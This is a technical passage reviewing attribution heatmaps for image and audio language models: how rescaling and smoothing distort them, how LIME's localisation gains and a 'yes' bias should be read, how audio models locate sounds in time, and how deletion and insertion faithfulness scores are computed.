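Before anyone sees a heatmap, software has usually rescaled, smoothed and coloured it. The most misleading step can be min–max scaling, which subtracts the lowest score in the image and divides by the range:

$$\tilde{\Phi}_i = \frac{\Phi_i - \Phi_{\min}}{\Phi_{\max} - \Phi_{\min}}$$

In the nearly flat map, this rescaling turns 0.182% into 1 and 0.173% into 0. The racket becomes bright red on a dark blue background, although its enrichment is only 1.05. Dividing by the maximum without subtracting the minimum would give 1 for the racket and 0.95 for everything else, so the whole image would look red. If the nearly flat map and the patchy one were both shown on a scale from 0 to 2%, the nearly flat map's two values would be at 9.1% and 8.6% of the range, and readers could hardly tell them apart.

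Arras and colleagues scale each heatmap to its own maximum, which shows where a map peaks but not whether one map is stronger than another. For this reason, *LOCUS* puts the heatmaps on a common scale when it compares two models side by side.

Rescaling can also affect the scores. Calculating localisation after min–max scaling would raise the nearly flat map's score from 10.6% to 100%. Allouche and Keshet normalise relevance to between 0 and 1 across samples, so their localisation figures depend on whether they subtracted a minimum. In ERCR, Liang and colleagues apply min–max scaling to the map from each image size before averaging the maps, so a nearly flat map from one size counts as much as a strongly focused map from another.

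Upsampling makes a map look more precise than it is. LLaVA-1.5's 576 scores become 112,896 coloured pixels, and smooth interpolation can produce a contour that seems to follow the frame of the racket. The map has no detail finer than one patch, and showing the patches as plain squares would make that clear.

Smoothing can also remove evidence. ERCR's final filter works on blocks of three by three tokens and reduces isolated peaks. In the patchy map, it would dim the misleading spot on the shoe, but it could also dim a distant ball that occupies a single token. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* reports that a slight blur improved the pointing scores of three methods, including LRP, so smoothing can change a method's score as well as the map's appearance.

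Many programs set negative scores to zero before drawing the map, which hides evidence against the answer. If the court lowered the logit for "yes", it looks the same as a patch that had no effect. A color scale with white at zero, red above and blue below keeps the difference visible. For maps without negative values, a scale that runs evenly from dark to light is safer than a rainbow scale, whose changes of hue can suggest edges that aren't in the scores.

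Each of Qwen2-Audio's perceptual tokens covers all the frequency bands, so a map drawn over a spectrogram can show when the relevant sound occurred but not at what pitch. The spectrogram also uses colour for loudness, so a loud passage can look relevant when it isn't. Drawing the map as a separate strip below the spectrogram or waveform avoids this confusion. The figure should also show the silence that pads the clip to the encoder's 30-second window, because cropping it may remove some of the relevance. A one-second bark takes up 10% of a ten-second clip but only 3.3% of that window.

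The choice of examples can matter more than any of these settings. Arras and colleagues selected their examples automatically, taking the questions on which the model was most confident. This prevents hand-picking but still favours good maps, since LRP's average localisation was 0.90 on very confident answers and 0.85 on all correct ones. A random sample would be more representative.

Shen mentions that instructing the model to locate the important regions before it answers can also produce more concentrated heatmaps. The resulting map may be accurate, but it explains the model's response to a different prompt.

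A figure that shows an attribution map should report:

- the model, the full prompt, the output tokens that the map explains and whether the answer was correct
- the image or audio's share of the total relevance, which the colours don't show
- the relevance localisation, the size of the annotated region, and the scores of a centred blob and of the map for a different question
- the original token grid and any upsampling, smoothing or filtering
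- the limits of the colour scale, whether other maps share it, and what happened to negative scores
- the rule for choosing the examples, with some failures among them

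## Whether optimised relevance lands on the right region

To test LIME's maps, Allouche and Keshet used pictures and recordings in which people had marked the evidence. They took 100 questions from POPE, a benchmark for testing whether models can tell if a named object is in a photograph, all about objects that were present. For audio, they asked whether a given sound was present in each of 100 clips from DCASE 2019, whose annotators noted when each sound starts and stops. They computed one map under ordinary decoding and one under LIME, then compared the two maps on relevance localisation and perceptual utilisation (the share of all relevance assigned to the image or audio).

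| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation, unaltered model | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Localisation, LIME | 0.351 | 0.57 |
| Localisation, LIME with the region supplied | 0.37 | 0.585 |
| Utilisation, unaltered model | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Utilisation, LIME | 0.17 | 0.42 |

Both measures rose on both models, but on LLaVA-1.5 about 65% of the image's relevance still fell outside the box. Multiplying the two averages gives a rough estimate of where the extra relevance went. The box's share of all relevance, text included, rose from 2.7% to 6.0%, while the share for the rest of the image rose from 7.3% to 11.0%. So a little under half of the relevance that LIME moved into the image fell inside the box.

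How good that is depends on the size of the boxes, which Allouche and Keshet do not report. Their appendix gives the formula for the chance level but no value. If the boxes cover 10% of the picture on average, LIME's localisation is 3.5 times chance, but if they cover more than 35%, spreading the relevance more evenly could explain the whole rise. Boxes that large seem unlikely for everyday photographs, but reporting the average box size would rule them out.

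LIME achieved 81% of the gain of the version given the region on LLaVA-1.5, and 95% on Qwen2-Audio. These percentages don't show near-perfect targeting, because even the version given the region left 63% of LLaVA-1.5's image relevance outside the box. The two losses also push text tokens down equally, so they would produce similar scores if most of the push falls on a few text tokens.

The gain on Qwen2-Audio is about three times the gain on LLaVA-1.5, but LIME also used a much weaker KL penalty there and a learning rate of 0.0005 instead of 0.0003. SALMONN, another audio model, ran with the same settings as LLaVA-1.5, and its localisation rose only from 0.19 to about 0.28. The looser settings may therefore matter more than the change from pictures to sound.

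### A score that is also the target

The loss rewards utilisation directly, so a rise in utilisation shows only that the optimisation worked. Utilisation is also a doubtful proxy for accuracy when comparing models. Before any optimisation, Qwen2.5-VL's utilisation is 0.43, more than four times LLaVA-1.5's, but the two models are about equally accurate on POPE's questions about COCO photographs. Qwen2.5-VL answers 85.3% correctly, and Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured 85.5% for LLaVA-1.5 in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. Raising utilisation within one model could still improve its accuracy, but that needs separate evidence.

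Localisation is better evidence, since the loss does not use the region and is lower when relevance is spread evenly. But it is not fully independent, because the loss and the test both rely on AttnLRP. If AttnLRP misestimates the effect of a change to the keys and values, LIME can lower the loss through that error, and the test will not reveal it. A different mapping method, such as a mask search over the image, could check the altered model's maps.

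Allouche and Keshet also asked whether relevance moved more when LIME corrected an answer. Every object in this test was present, so the correct answer was always "yes", and the answers they call hallucinated were "no".

| LLaVA-1.5's answer | Items | Change in utilisation | Change in localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No", then "yes" with LIME | 23 | +0.121 | +0.147 |
| "Yes" both times | 64 | +0.058 | +0.071 |
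| "No" both times | 11 | +0.031 | +0.026 |
| "Yes", then "no" with LIME | 2 | +0.019 | −0.008 |

Localisation rose more than five times as much for corrected answers as for answers that stayed wrong. The standard deviation was about 0.05 in each group, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

Another problem with the comparison is that each map explains the answer the model gave. For the 23 corrected items, the first map explains "no" and the second explains "yes". There is little reason to expect a map for "no" to highlight a racket the model failed to recognise. Some of the +0.147 may therefore come from explaining a different word, and these 23 items account for 41% of the total rise in localisation. Mapping the logit of "yes" both times would remove the problem.

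For the 64 items whose answer stayed "yes", localisation rose by 0.071, with a margin of error of about 0.012, so LIME does move relevance towards the object. The increase is modest, but it is the cleanest result in the test because a changed answer cannot explain it.

The table also does not show that moving the relevance corrected the answers. A model may be more sensitive to changes in its keys and values on some pictures than on others. Where it is more sensitive, the same small change would shift the relevance further and be more likely to flip the answer, even if neither effect caused the other.

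### Changing which tokens the loss favours

Allouche and Keshet's second experiment is closer to a causal test. They varied only which tokens the loss favoured and in which direction, and kept the number of steps, the KL penalty and the other settings fixed. They measured accuracy, which is not part of the loss. According to their description, the questions were again all about objects that were present.

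| Target of the loss | Direction | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered model) | – | 83.24% | – |
| Random tokens | Raise | 83.35% | +0.11 |
| All image tokens (LIME) | Raise | 90.44% | +7.20 |
| Marked region | Raise | 92.12% | +8.88 |
| All image tokens | Lower | 82.65% | −0.59 |
| Marked region | Lower | 79.82% | −3.42 |

As one would hope, raising the region's relevance helped most, lowering it hurt most, and the random target did almost nothing. Allouche and Keshet conclude that the gain depends on which tokens receive the relevance, not merely on disturbing the model.

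The random target is a strange control, however, because it can include most of the image tokens that LIME targets. It has as many tokens as the image, drawn from the image and text together. If a prompt adds 64 text tokens to LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens, the random target covers 90% of the input, or about 518 image tokens and 58 text tokens.

With so much overlap, the two losses can be almost the same. Suppose one text token holds 97% of the softmax share. LIME pushes it down by 0.97, and the random version pushes it down by at least 0.968, while the pushes on all the other tokens are tiny. The two versions should then behave alike, yet one raised accuracy by 7.20 points and the other by 0.11. This gap is easier to explain if the shares were fairly even, because the small pushes would then matter. But LIME's low temperature exaggerates differences in relevance, so a fairly even split would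 be surprising. Publishing the shares would help settle this.

Lowering the region's relevance also did more damage than lowering the whole image's. Allouche and Keshet take this to mean the relevance that determines the answer is in the region. That may be right, but the loss divides the same total push among fewer tokens when it targets only the region. Each token in a 20-token region gets about 29 times the push it would get as one of the whole image's 576. A fairer control would lower the relevance of a region of the same size elsewhere in the image.

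The F1 scores in this experiment don't fit its description either. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) with the share of present objects that the model detects. If every object is present, no "yes" can be wrong, so precision is 100% and an accuracy of $a$ gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

which is always higher than $a$ unless the model is perfect. The unaltered model's 83.24% should come with an F1 of 90.9%, but the paper reports 83.12%. LIME's 90.44% should come with 95.0%, and the paper reports 89.88%. Both pairs look much more like the results on POPE's full random split, where half the objects are absent. If the experiment did include absent objects, it is unclear what region the supervised versions could have targeted.

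### A bias towards "yes"

Every object in the localisation test is present, so a model can improve its score just by saying "yes" more often. LIME raised the number of "yes" answers from 66 to 87 out of 100. The increase could come from better perception or from a general bias towards "yes", and it is impossible to tell which from these 100 items.

Such a bias has misled researchers before. Contrastive decoding methods subtract the logits a model produces for a distorted input, and are meant to remove hallucinated content. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) showed in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that they mostly push answers towards "yes". On POPE's random split, the correct answer was "yes" for half the questions, but LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" to only 39.2%. VCD, one of these methods, raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a harder set of questions, where the model already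 said "yes" 54.0% of the time, VCD raised that to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

The full POPE benchmark is a better test of LIME because half of the objects it asks about are absent from the picture. In its three splits, the absent objects are drawn at random, from common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture (the adversarial split). Allouche and Keshet report that LIME raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on COCO photographs from 79.83% to 87.89%.

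Accuracy and F1 together reveal how often the model says "yes" to each kind of question. Write $h$ for the hit rate, the share of present objects that get a "yes", and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the share of absent ones that do. With accuracy $A$ and equal numbers of both:

$$h = \frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{1-F_1}, \qquad f = h - (2A - 1)$$

| Split | Reported baseline: hits / false alarms | LIME: hits / false alarms |
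|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.7% / 9.7% | 85.2% / 4.7% |
| Popular | 76.9% / 16.9% | 87.4% / 11.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.0% / 24.9% | 79.1% / 8.1% |
| Average | 76.9% / 17.2% | 83.9% / 8.1% |

Compared with this baseline, LIME raised the hit rate and halved the false-alarm rate. A bias towards "yes" alone would have raised both, so it cannot explain the result.

But the baseline is weak. All six of its accuracy and F1 figures match those in *Look Twice Before You Answer* (2024), the MemVR paper, to two decimal places, so Allouche and Keshet probably reused them. Bendre and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The model answered 85.49% of the same benchmark's 9,000 questions correctly, with a hit rate of 76.7% and a false-alarm rate of 5.7%. The 2024 figures may come from sampling, where the model sometimes picks a less probable token at random.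 Yin and colleagues found that sampling makes LLaVA-1.5 noticeably less accurate on POPE.

LIME's hit rate is about 7 points higher than greedy decoding's and its false-alarm rate is about 2 points higher, as a shift towards "yes" would produce. Bendre and colleagues also tested a shift that uses no information about the picture. They added the same constant to the gap between the logits of "yes" and "no" on every question. The best constant reached 86.86%, a gain of 1.4 points over greedy decoding, compared with LIME's gain of 2.4.

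These are separate runs, so the comparison is approximate. LIME's remaining advantage of about one point may be real, but it is far smaller than the eight points in the headline result. Running LIME on questions where the unaltered model already answers "yes" too often would test this advantage properly, because a bias towards "yes" would lower accuracy there.

The baseline's hit rate is almost identical on all three splits, which suggests that the splits share their questions about present objects. If so, LIME's hit rate should be steady too, but it varies from 79% to 87%, so its figures for the individual splits need caution. The baseline's 77% also matches neither of the earlier experiments, in which the unaltered model answered 66 of 100 questions correctly in one and 83% in the other. If the true rate is 77%, a random sample of 100 would contain 66 or fewer correct answers only about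 one time in a hundred.

The other benchmarks are less prone to this kind of bias or make it easier to see. CHAIR checks captions for objects that are not in the picture. With LIME, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contained such an object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there (72% instead of 75.2%). With Qwen2.5-VL, the improvement was clearer, because the share fell from 25.6% to 21.2% and coverage rose slightly. Bendre and colleagues measured 50.0% for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, so a weak baseline explains little of that model's drop, though they allowed much longer captions.

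In Audio Hallucination QA, which asks whether a sound is present in a clip, LIME raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 56.2% to 63.4% on the random split. The unaltered model rarely answered "yes", and LIME made it answer "yes" more often. Accuracy and F1 imply that correct "yes" answers rose from 8% to 19% of all questions. Wrong "yes" answers also rose, by three to six percentage points depending on the split. The net effect is positive, but part of it clearly comes from a shift towards answering "yes".

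### Maps that move while the answer stays

LIME moved relevance towards the object without changing the answer in 64 of the 100 localisation items. Earlier work on image classifiers is a reason to treat that result with caution. Dombrowski and colleagues changed heatmaps by making barely visible changes to the picture, and traced this weakness largely to the curvature of the network's output function. Where the function bends sharply, its slope can change a lot while its value hardly changes, and many maps depend on the slope. Smoothing the explanation made the maps harder to manipulate. LIME relies partly on the same curvature, because its search uses second derivatives, which measure curvature.

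Changing the model can have the same effect as changing the picture. Heo and colleagues (2019) retrained classifiers to change their maps systematically. According to *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), this could increase the total relevance inside a chosen part of every image with only a very mild loss of accuracy. LIME does something similar when it is given the region, but it does not change the weights. The 2020 paper goes further and alters models to produce arbitrary target maps without changing any class probability.

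*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) shows directly that the heatmap for a model combining images and text can be moved while the prediction stays the same. It introduces X-Shift, an attack on CLIP, which LLaVA-1.5 uses as its image encoder. The attack makes small changes to a limited number of pixels, using one loss term to draw the heatmap towards a chosen concept and another to preserve the prediction. In one example, CLIP still recognised a bench, but the heatmap moved from the bench to the background.

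Across three datasets and three versions of CLIP, no class probability changed by more than 0.004. The overlap between the brightest patches before and after the attack ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, where 1 means no change. The attack's effect varied widely by dataset and was weakest on the Flickr30k photographs. Ordinary attacks, which try to change the prediction, did not shift the heatmaps in the same way, even when they changed the picture much more.

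The maps in this test are easier to attack than LRP maps. They compare each patch's vector with the vector for a word, but CLIP's prediction comes from a separate summary vector for the whole image. An attacker can therefore change the patch vectors while barely changing the summary vector. Decoding maps such as TAM's have a similar weakness. LRP follows the computation that leads to the answer, which should make it harder to fool, but Heo and colleagues included it among their targets, as did Dombrowski and colleagues. X-Shift covers neither LRP nor models that write text.

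LIME differs from all of these because it can change the model's answers as well as the map. When Allouche and Keshet changed the target of the loss, accuracy changed too, which would not happen if LIME affected only the explanation. For the 64 unchanged answers, though, the higher localisation could mean that the model now relies more on the object, or only that its relevance scores have moved.

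The runs that lowered the region's relevance could help distinguish these possibilities. LLaVA-1.5 still answered 79.8% of the questions correctly in those runs, but Allouche and Keshet do not report where the relevance moved. If it moved off the object while the model kept answering "yes" with the same confidence, then its position has little influence on the answer, and a rise in localisation under LIME would mean less.

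## Locating sounds in time

In a recording, the annotated region is a span of time, often a short one. A one-second bark fills only 3.3% of Qwen2-Audio's 30-second window. Sounds can also overlap completely, whereas in a photograph a nearer object usually hides part of the one behind it. A model's attention to its audio tokens never falls to zero, even when the recording is silent.

### Overlapping sounds

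A map over time gives each moment one score. If a dog barks while a door slams, the map can't show which sound produced the score. Some of the relevance that Allouche and Keshet found in the correct time span with LIME could therefore belong to other sounds.

*TRACE* (Morais, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds ten-second scenes from separate recordings, so the start and end of every sound are known. It masks short windows of the audio to estimate how much each window contributes to the answer. It then reports the share of this contribution that falls on the queried sound, on the other sounds and outside both, with a separate count for windows that belong to two sounds. This count shows how much of the map is ambiguous but doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

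Zhang, Li and Du (2026), in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, mixed two or three known recordings and asked eight models whether a given sound was present. They then deleted one sound at a time to test which sounds the answer depended on. In one mixture of a creaking door and footsteps, Qwen3-Omni-30B correctly said that it heard a creak. Its log-probability for "present" was 3.63 higher than for "absent". Deleting the creak lowered this margin to 2.87, but deleting the footsteps lowered it to 0.88. The model was therefore more confident that it heard a creak when only the footsteps remained than when only the creak did.

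This kind of reversal affected 6.3% of 18,911 correct answers. Among questions that the models answered correctly at every volume, the share rose from 4.9% when the queried sound was 5 decibels louder than the others to 8.4% when it was 5 decibels quieter. A time map of such an answer could match the annotated span exactly and still attribute the answer to the wrong sound.

### Attention heads that follow the question

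Each attention layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel. Qwen2-Audio has 1,024 heads in total. In *When Sounds Turn Heads*, Woo, Jeong and Chung (2026) looked for the few heads whose attention moves to whichever sound the question names.

They took 30-second clips in which two sounds, $A$ and $B$, each occur once. Let $m_{AB}$ be the share of a head's audio attention that falls in the interval of sound $A$ when the question is about sound $B$, and define $m_{AA}$, $m_{BB}$ and $m_{BA}$ in the same way. They measured these shares from the last token of the sound's name in the question. The query-following score is:

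$$\mathrm{QF} = \frac{(m_{AA} - m_{AB}) + (m_{BB} - m_{BA})}{2}$$

Suppose a head puts 30% of its audio attention on the bark when the question is about the bark, and 10% when the question is about the slam. Suppose it also puts 25% on the slam when the question is about the slam, and 5% when the question is about the bark. Both differences are 20 percentage points, so the score is 0.20. A head that divides its attention the same way for both questions scores zero, even if it puts 30% on the bark and its map would match the annotation for the bark.

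For each model, Woo and colleagues chose the eight heads with the highest average score on 23 recordings, then tested the same heads on other recordings. They scored 0.207 for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.150 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.169 for Audio Flamingo 3. Random sets of eight heads from the same layers, with similar total attention to audio, nearly always scored below 0.072, 0.026 and 0.042 respectively.

Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, selected 20 heads whose total attention to audio best predicted whether the answer was correct. This total helps to show whether a model is using the recording at all, but it can't show when the sound occurs.

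Woo and colleagues also tested whether the timestamps depend on the heads they had selected. When they blocked those heads' attention to the queried sound, Qwen2.5-Omni's odds of preferring the correct interval to another sound's interval fell by a factor of 2.2, compared with 1.1 for random heads. But the selected heads attended more to the sound, so blocking them removed more attention. When random heads lost the same amount of attention, the difference was no longer significant for Qwen2.5-Omni, or for Audio Flamingo 3 in one of two comparisons.

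In 10 of 11 comparisons, setting the heads' entire output to zero made the generated timestamps worse than removing random heads did, and in seven of those the difference was clear. This suggests that the heads contribute to the answer, but they might do so by helping to identify the sound or format the answer rather than by supplying the time.

### Subtracting silence

To turn the heads into a map, Woo and colleagues ran each model twice, once on the recording and once on silence of the same length. With $a^x$ for a head's attention to each moment of the recording and $a^0$ for its attention to silence, the map is:

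$$b = \frac{[a^x - a^0]_+}{\sum [a^x - a^0]_+}$$

The plus sign means that negative differences become zero. Suppose a head's attention to the four parts of a clip is 0.40, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.15, and its attention to silence is 0.50, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20. Only the third part gets more attention than it does with silence, so it gets all the weight in that head's map, even though the first part gets the most attention in the clip. The final map averages the heads, giving more weight to those with concentrated maps.

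Dividing by the sum has the same drawback as rescaling a heatmap's colours. Even if the recording hardly changes a head's attention, the division magnifies the small differences into a full map. The subtraction mainly helped one of the three models. Leaving it out of Woo and colleagues' final method lowered Qwen2-Audio's score on household recordings by 0.121, but changed the other two models' scores by less than 0.01.

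A decoder then smooths the map, applies a threshold and returns one interval. The table shows how much this interval overlaps the annotated one, measured as intersection over union. UnAV-100 contains everyday videos, and RealDESED contains household recordings released after the models were trained. The last two columns show results for another method, head-guided decoding, which scores many candidate intervals by how much of the map they contain and, in some settings, by the probability the model assigns them.

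| Model and recordings | Model's answer | Read from heads | Guided by random heads | Guided by selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, UnAV-100 | 0.210 | 0.327 | 0.276 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2-Audio, UnAV-100 | 0.069 | 0.213 | 0.132 | 0.235 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, UnAV-100 | 0.092 | 0.311 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, RealDESED | 0.359 | 0.485 | 0.452 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2-Audio, RealDESED | 0.066 | 0.413 | 0.278 | 0.480 |
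| Audio Flamingo 3, RealDESED | 0.108 | 0.464 | 0.268 | 0.559 |

Reading the eight selected heads beats the model's own answer every time. However, random heads achieve 35% to 69% of the gain from guided decoding. Other heads probably hold some timing information too. Woo and colleagues also tuned the settings separately for the random heads, and those settings may capture how long a typical sound lasts. The fair measure of the selected heads is therefore how much they outperform the random ones.

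The same applies to cases in which the heads located a sound that the answer missed. Woo and colleagues counted a case when the heads' interval had an overlap of at least 0.5 and the answer's had an overlap below 0.1. This happened for 15.9% of the timestamps that Qwen2.5-Omni gave for sounds present in the household recordings, 35.4% of Qwen2-Audio's and 31.0% of Audio Flamingo 3's. With random heads, the figures were 9.8%, 19.8% and 10.2%. The reverse, a correct answer that the selected heads missed, never exceeded 2%.

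None of this helps when a model wrongly classifies the sound as absent, because the method keeps that decision. The results also come from short clips. In the two datasets in the table, each queried sound occurred once and lasted one to ten seconds.

### Steering attention with an instruction

Lin and Lee (2026), in *Steering Where to Listen*, located sounds in time without selecting attention heads. They gave a model the same audio with two instructions, one asking which part contained a named sound and the other asking it to analyse everything. The difference between the model's internal vectors in the two runs is a steering vector. They added a small multiple of this vector during a third run and measured where attention to the audio increased most compared with an unsteered run.

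Their 500 test recordings each contained three clips of about five seconds, separated by a second of noise. The reader slid a window of the correct length along the recording and chose the position with the largest relative growth in attention. The table gives the percentage of the true interval that the window covered. In the rows marked "asked", the model had to state the start time, and the prompt included the sound's duration.

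| Method | First clip | Middle clip | Last clip | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random window | 20.81 | 41.61 | 20.81 | 27.74 |
| Qwen2-Audio, asked | 36.86 | 53.04 | 5.61 | 31.84 |
| Qwen2-Audio, steered | 36.90 | 73.39 | 72.32 | 60.87 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, asked | 98.91 | 33.46 | 7.87 | 46.75 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, steered | 73.98 | 48.31 | 83.87 | 68.72 |

A random window does twice as well on the middle clip because it can overlap that clip from either side, so Audio Flamingo 3's 48.31% on that clip is only slightly better than chance. Always choosing the same clip, a stricter baseline, would score about 33% overall. Qwen2-Audio's stated times score just below that, while both steered results are far above it.

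These percentages aren't comparable with Woo and colleagues' overlaps. A window of the right length that covers 61% of the true interval has an intersection over union of only 0.44. Lin and Lee's reader is also given the sound's length and only has to find where it starts, and their sounds never overlap and are equally loud. Woo and colleagues had to estimate both ends of the interval in natural recordings.

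### Bias in the timestamps

In *Not in Sync*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how far models misplace sounds in time. The average error of Voxtral-Mini, a small audio model, grew from 0.9 seconds in 5-second clips to 23.5 seconds in 120-second clips, while a conventional sound detector's error rose only from 0.2 to 2.9 seconds. As a share of clip length, though, Voxtral-Mini's error stayed close to 20%. If sounds started at evenly spread times, always answering with the clip's midpoint would give an average error of 25%.

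Yao and colleagues also found that Voxtral-Mini's errors are largest near the start and end of a clip. They attribute this to early layers, whose attention goes to both ends of the clip regardless of its content. Attention in later layers peaks at the relevant words, but the researchers suggest the early bias still distorts the timestamp.

There is little evidence for this explanation. The attention analysis uses one model, Qwen2-Audio, and one 30-second talk, and the text and figure caption contradict each other on whether early attention is mainly at the end or the start. Random guessing would also produce larger errors near the ends of a clip, because a guess can be further from the correct time there. The second column below gives the expected error for a time picked uniformly at random from a 60-second clip.

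| Position of the sound | Voxtral-Mini's error | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 23.9 s | 24.8 s |
| Second fifth | 19.0 s | 17.6 s |
| Middle fifth | 14.7 s | 15.2 s |
| Fourth fifth | 19.8 s | 17.6 s |
| Last fifth | 30.3 s | 24.8 s |

At this length the model does no better than guessing, so attention is not needed to explain the pattern. In 10-second clips the errors are far smaller than guessing would produce, and the early bias could contribute there. A fixed bias towards the ends would still distort a raw attention map, but both query following and silence subtraction would largely cancel it.

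Timing information can also be present in a model without affecting the answer. In *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) separated these stages in multiple-choice questions by blocking attention between groups of tokens. Blocking attention from the answer options to the audio hurt performance most in early-to-middle layers (around 8 to 12 in Qwen2-Audio), both before and after training on questions that require listening. Blocking attention from the final answer to the options made little difference before this training, but clearly hurt performance afterwards, around layers 18 to 22.

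So the training mainly changed how the model used the evidence, and a map of the early stage could look much the same before and after. However, the effect before training was small partly because all the options were blocked at once. In the untrained Qwen2-Audio, blocking the correct option lowered the probability of the right answer and blocking the wrong options raised it, so the two effects partly cancelled out.

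### Attention and contributions to the answer

Attention weights also leave out what a head reads from each token. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, compared them with a method that traces each word's logit back to the tokens. Their method, MALT, keeps the attention weights fixed and credits each position with what its value vector adds to the logit. It then adds up the credit by source:

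$$\ell = C_{\text{video}} + C_{\text{audio}} + C_{\text{prompt}} + C_{\text{earlier words}} + C_{\text{other}}$$

The last term collects everything that doesn't belong to a source, such as constants inside the attention layers. In one example, a man is on screen while a baby cries out of view. The method attributes the word "man" more to the video and "baby" more to the audio.

To test the scores, Cascone and colleagues replaced the audio with silence or the video with black frames and checked which change lowered a word's logit more. For Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, replacing the video lowered it more for 464 of 543 words. Attention scores ranked the video first for nearly every word, so they agreed with the test 85–86% of the time, but always guessing "video" would do equally well. When the words that depend more on audio and those that depend more on video are given equal total weight, agreement with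 the test is 50–55% for attention, 76% for MALT and 75% for AttnLRP, which LIME uses. On another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, no method clearly beat 50%.

These attention scores average over all the heads, which could hide a few that follow the sound. The result is a reason to distrust averaged attention, but it doesn't contradict Woo and colleagues' findings about eight selected heads. It also concerns which source a word came from, and Cascone and colleagues show the timing of the audio credit only in example figures.

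The experiment also raises a problem for silence subtraction. In both versions of MiniCPM-o, silencing the audio made the words *more* likely on average. When Cascone and colleagues used faint white noise instead of silence in MiniCPM-o 4.5, the effect reversed for words that name the source of a sound, such as "baby". A map that subtracts silence therefore depends on how the model responds to silence.

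### Moving the sound

A map can match an annotation because the model has learned where a sound usually occurs. Applause often comes at the end of a recording, so a head might attend to the last few seconds whenever a question mentions applause, without detecting the applause itself. Its map would match the annotation in most recordings, and it could also pass the query-swap test because its attention changes with the question.

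Moving the applause to the beginning would reveal this. Woo and colleagues ran this kind of test on synthetic mixtures, moving one sound and measuring attention at its new position. They compared the increase in attention with two controls. In one, they swapped only the background audio to check whether the edit itself drew attention. In the other, they asked about a different sound, since a loud noise might draw attention wherever it is placed.

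After adjusting for the controls, the share of the selected heads' attention at the new position rose by 0.669 for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.496 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.558 for Audio Flamingo 3. For 90 per cent of random head sets, the rise was below 0.269, 0.155 and 0.171, respectively. Attention at the old position fell by similar amounts. The pattern was the same but weaker in two other models, Gemma-4 and Voxtral-Mini.

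Swapping two sounds in a recording can also reveal where a model stores their order. Primus and Widmer (2026), in *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, made pairs of recordings with the same two sounds in opposite orders. They copied internal vectors from one run into the other and recorded which copies changed the answer to a before-or-after question. In early layers, copying the vectors at the audio tokens had the most effect. In middle layers, copying only the vectors at the tokens that name the sounds was enough to shift the answer substantially. A late-layer map of attention to the audio may therefore miss the step where the model determined the order.

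Those name tokens encode only a rough position in time. A small network trained to read the time from them was off by about 3.5 to 4 seconds in a 30-second clip. Pushing them towards "earlier" or "later" reversed 71–84% of the before-or-after answers that opposed the push, but did not reliably change the stated start times. A map that is a good guide for before-or-after questions could therefore be a poor guide for questions about start times.

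The same test works on the answers themselves. *Heard But Not Said* (2026) asked models to time musical moments, and most gave a fixed answer that depended only on the type of question. For four models, most answers stayed the same after the audio was shuffled. A fixed answer can still be right when the sound happens to be in the usual place. In Lin and Lee's test, Audio Flamingo 3's stated times covered 98.91% of the sounds at the start of a recording and 7.87% of those at the end, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a benchmark whose sounds all came at the start.

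## Removing and restoring the highlighted evidence

A map can match an annotation perfectly without showing what the model's answer depends on. To test whether a map is faithful to the model, researchers remove the parts of the input that the map highlights and measure how much the model's confidence in its answer falls. These tests need no annotations, so they also work when the answer is wrong.

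### Working out the two scores

Suppose LLaVA-1.5 gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 for the photograph with the tennis racket and 0.40 for a fully blurred copy. A program sorts the patches by their scores on the map. In the deletion test, it blurs the highest-scoring fifth of the patches, runs the model again and records the probability of "yes", then repeats these steps with the next fifth until the whole picture is blurred. In the insertion test, it starts with the blurred copy and restores the patches in the same order.

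To make different questions comparable, the program can rescale each probability $p_k$ so that the original picture gets 1 and the blurred one gets 0:

$$r_k = \frac{p_k - p_{\text{blurred}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{blurred}}}$$

| Share of patches changed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, probability | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
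| Deletion, rescaled | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Insertion, probability | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Insertion, rescaled | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each score is the area under its rescaled curve. With steps of 0.2 and half weight for the two end points, the deletion score is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.24. The insertion score is 0.2 × (0.7 + 0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.82. Low deletion scores and high insertion scores are good.

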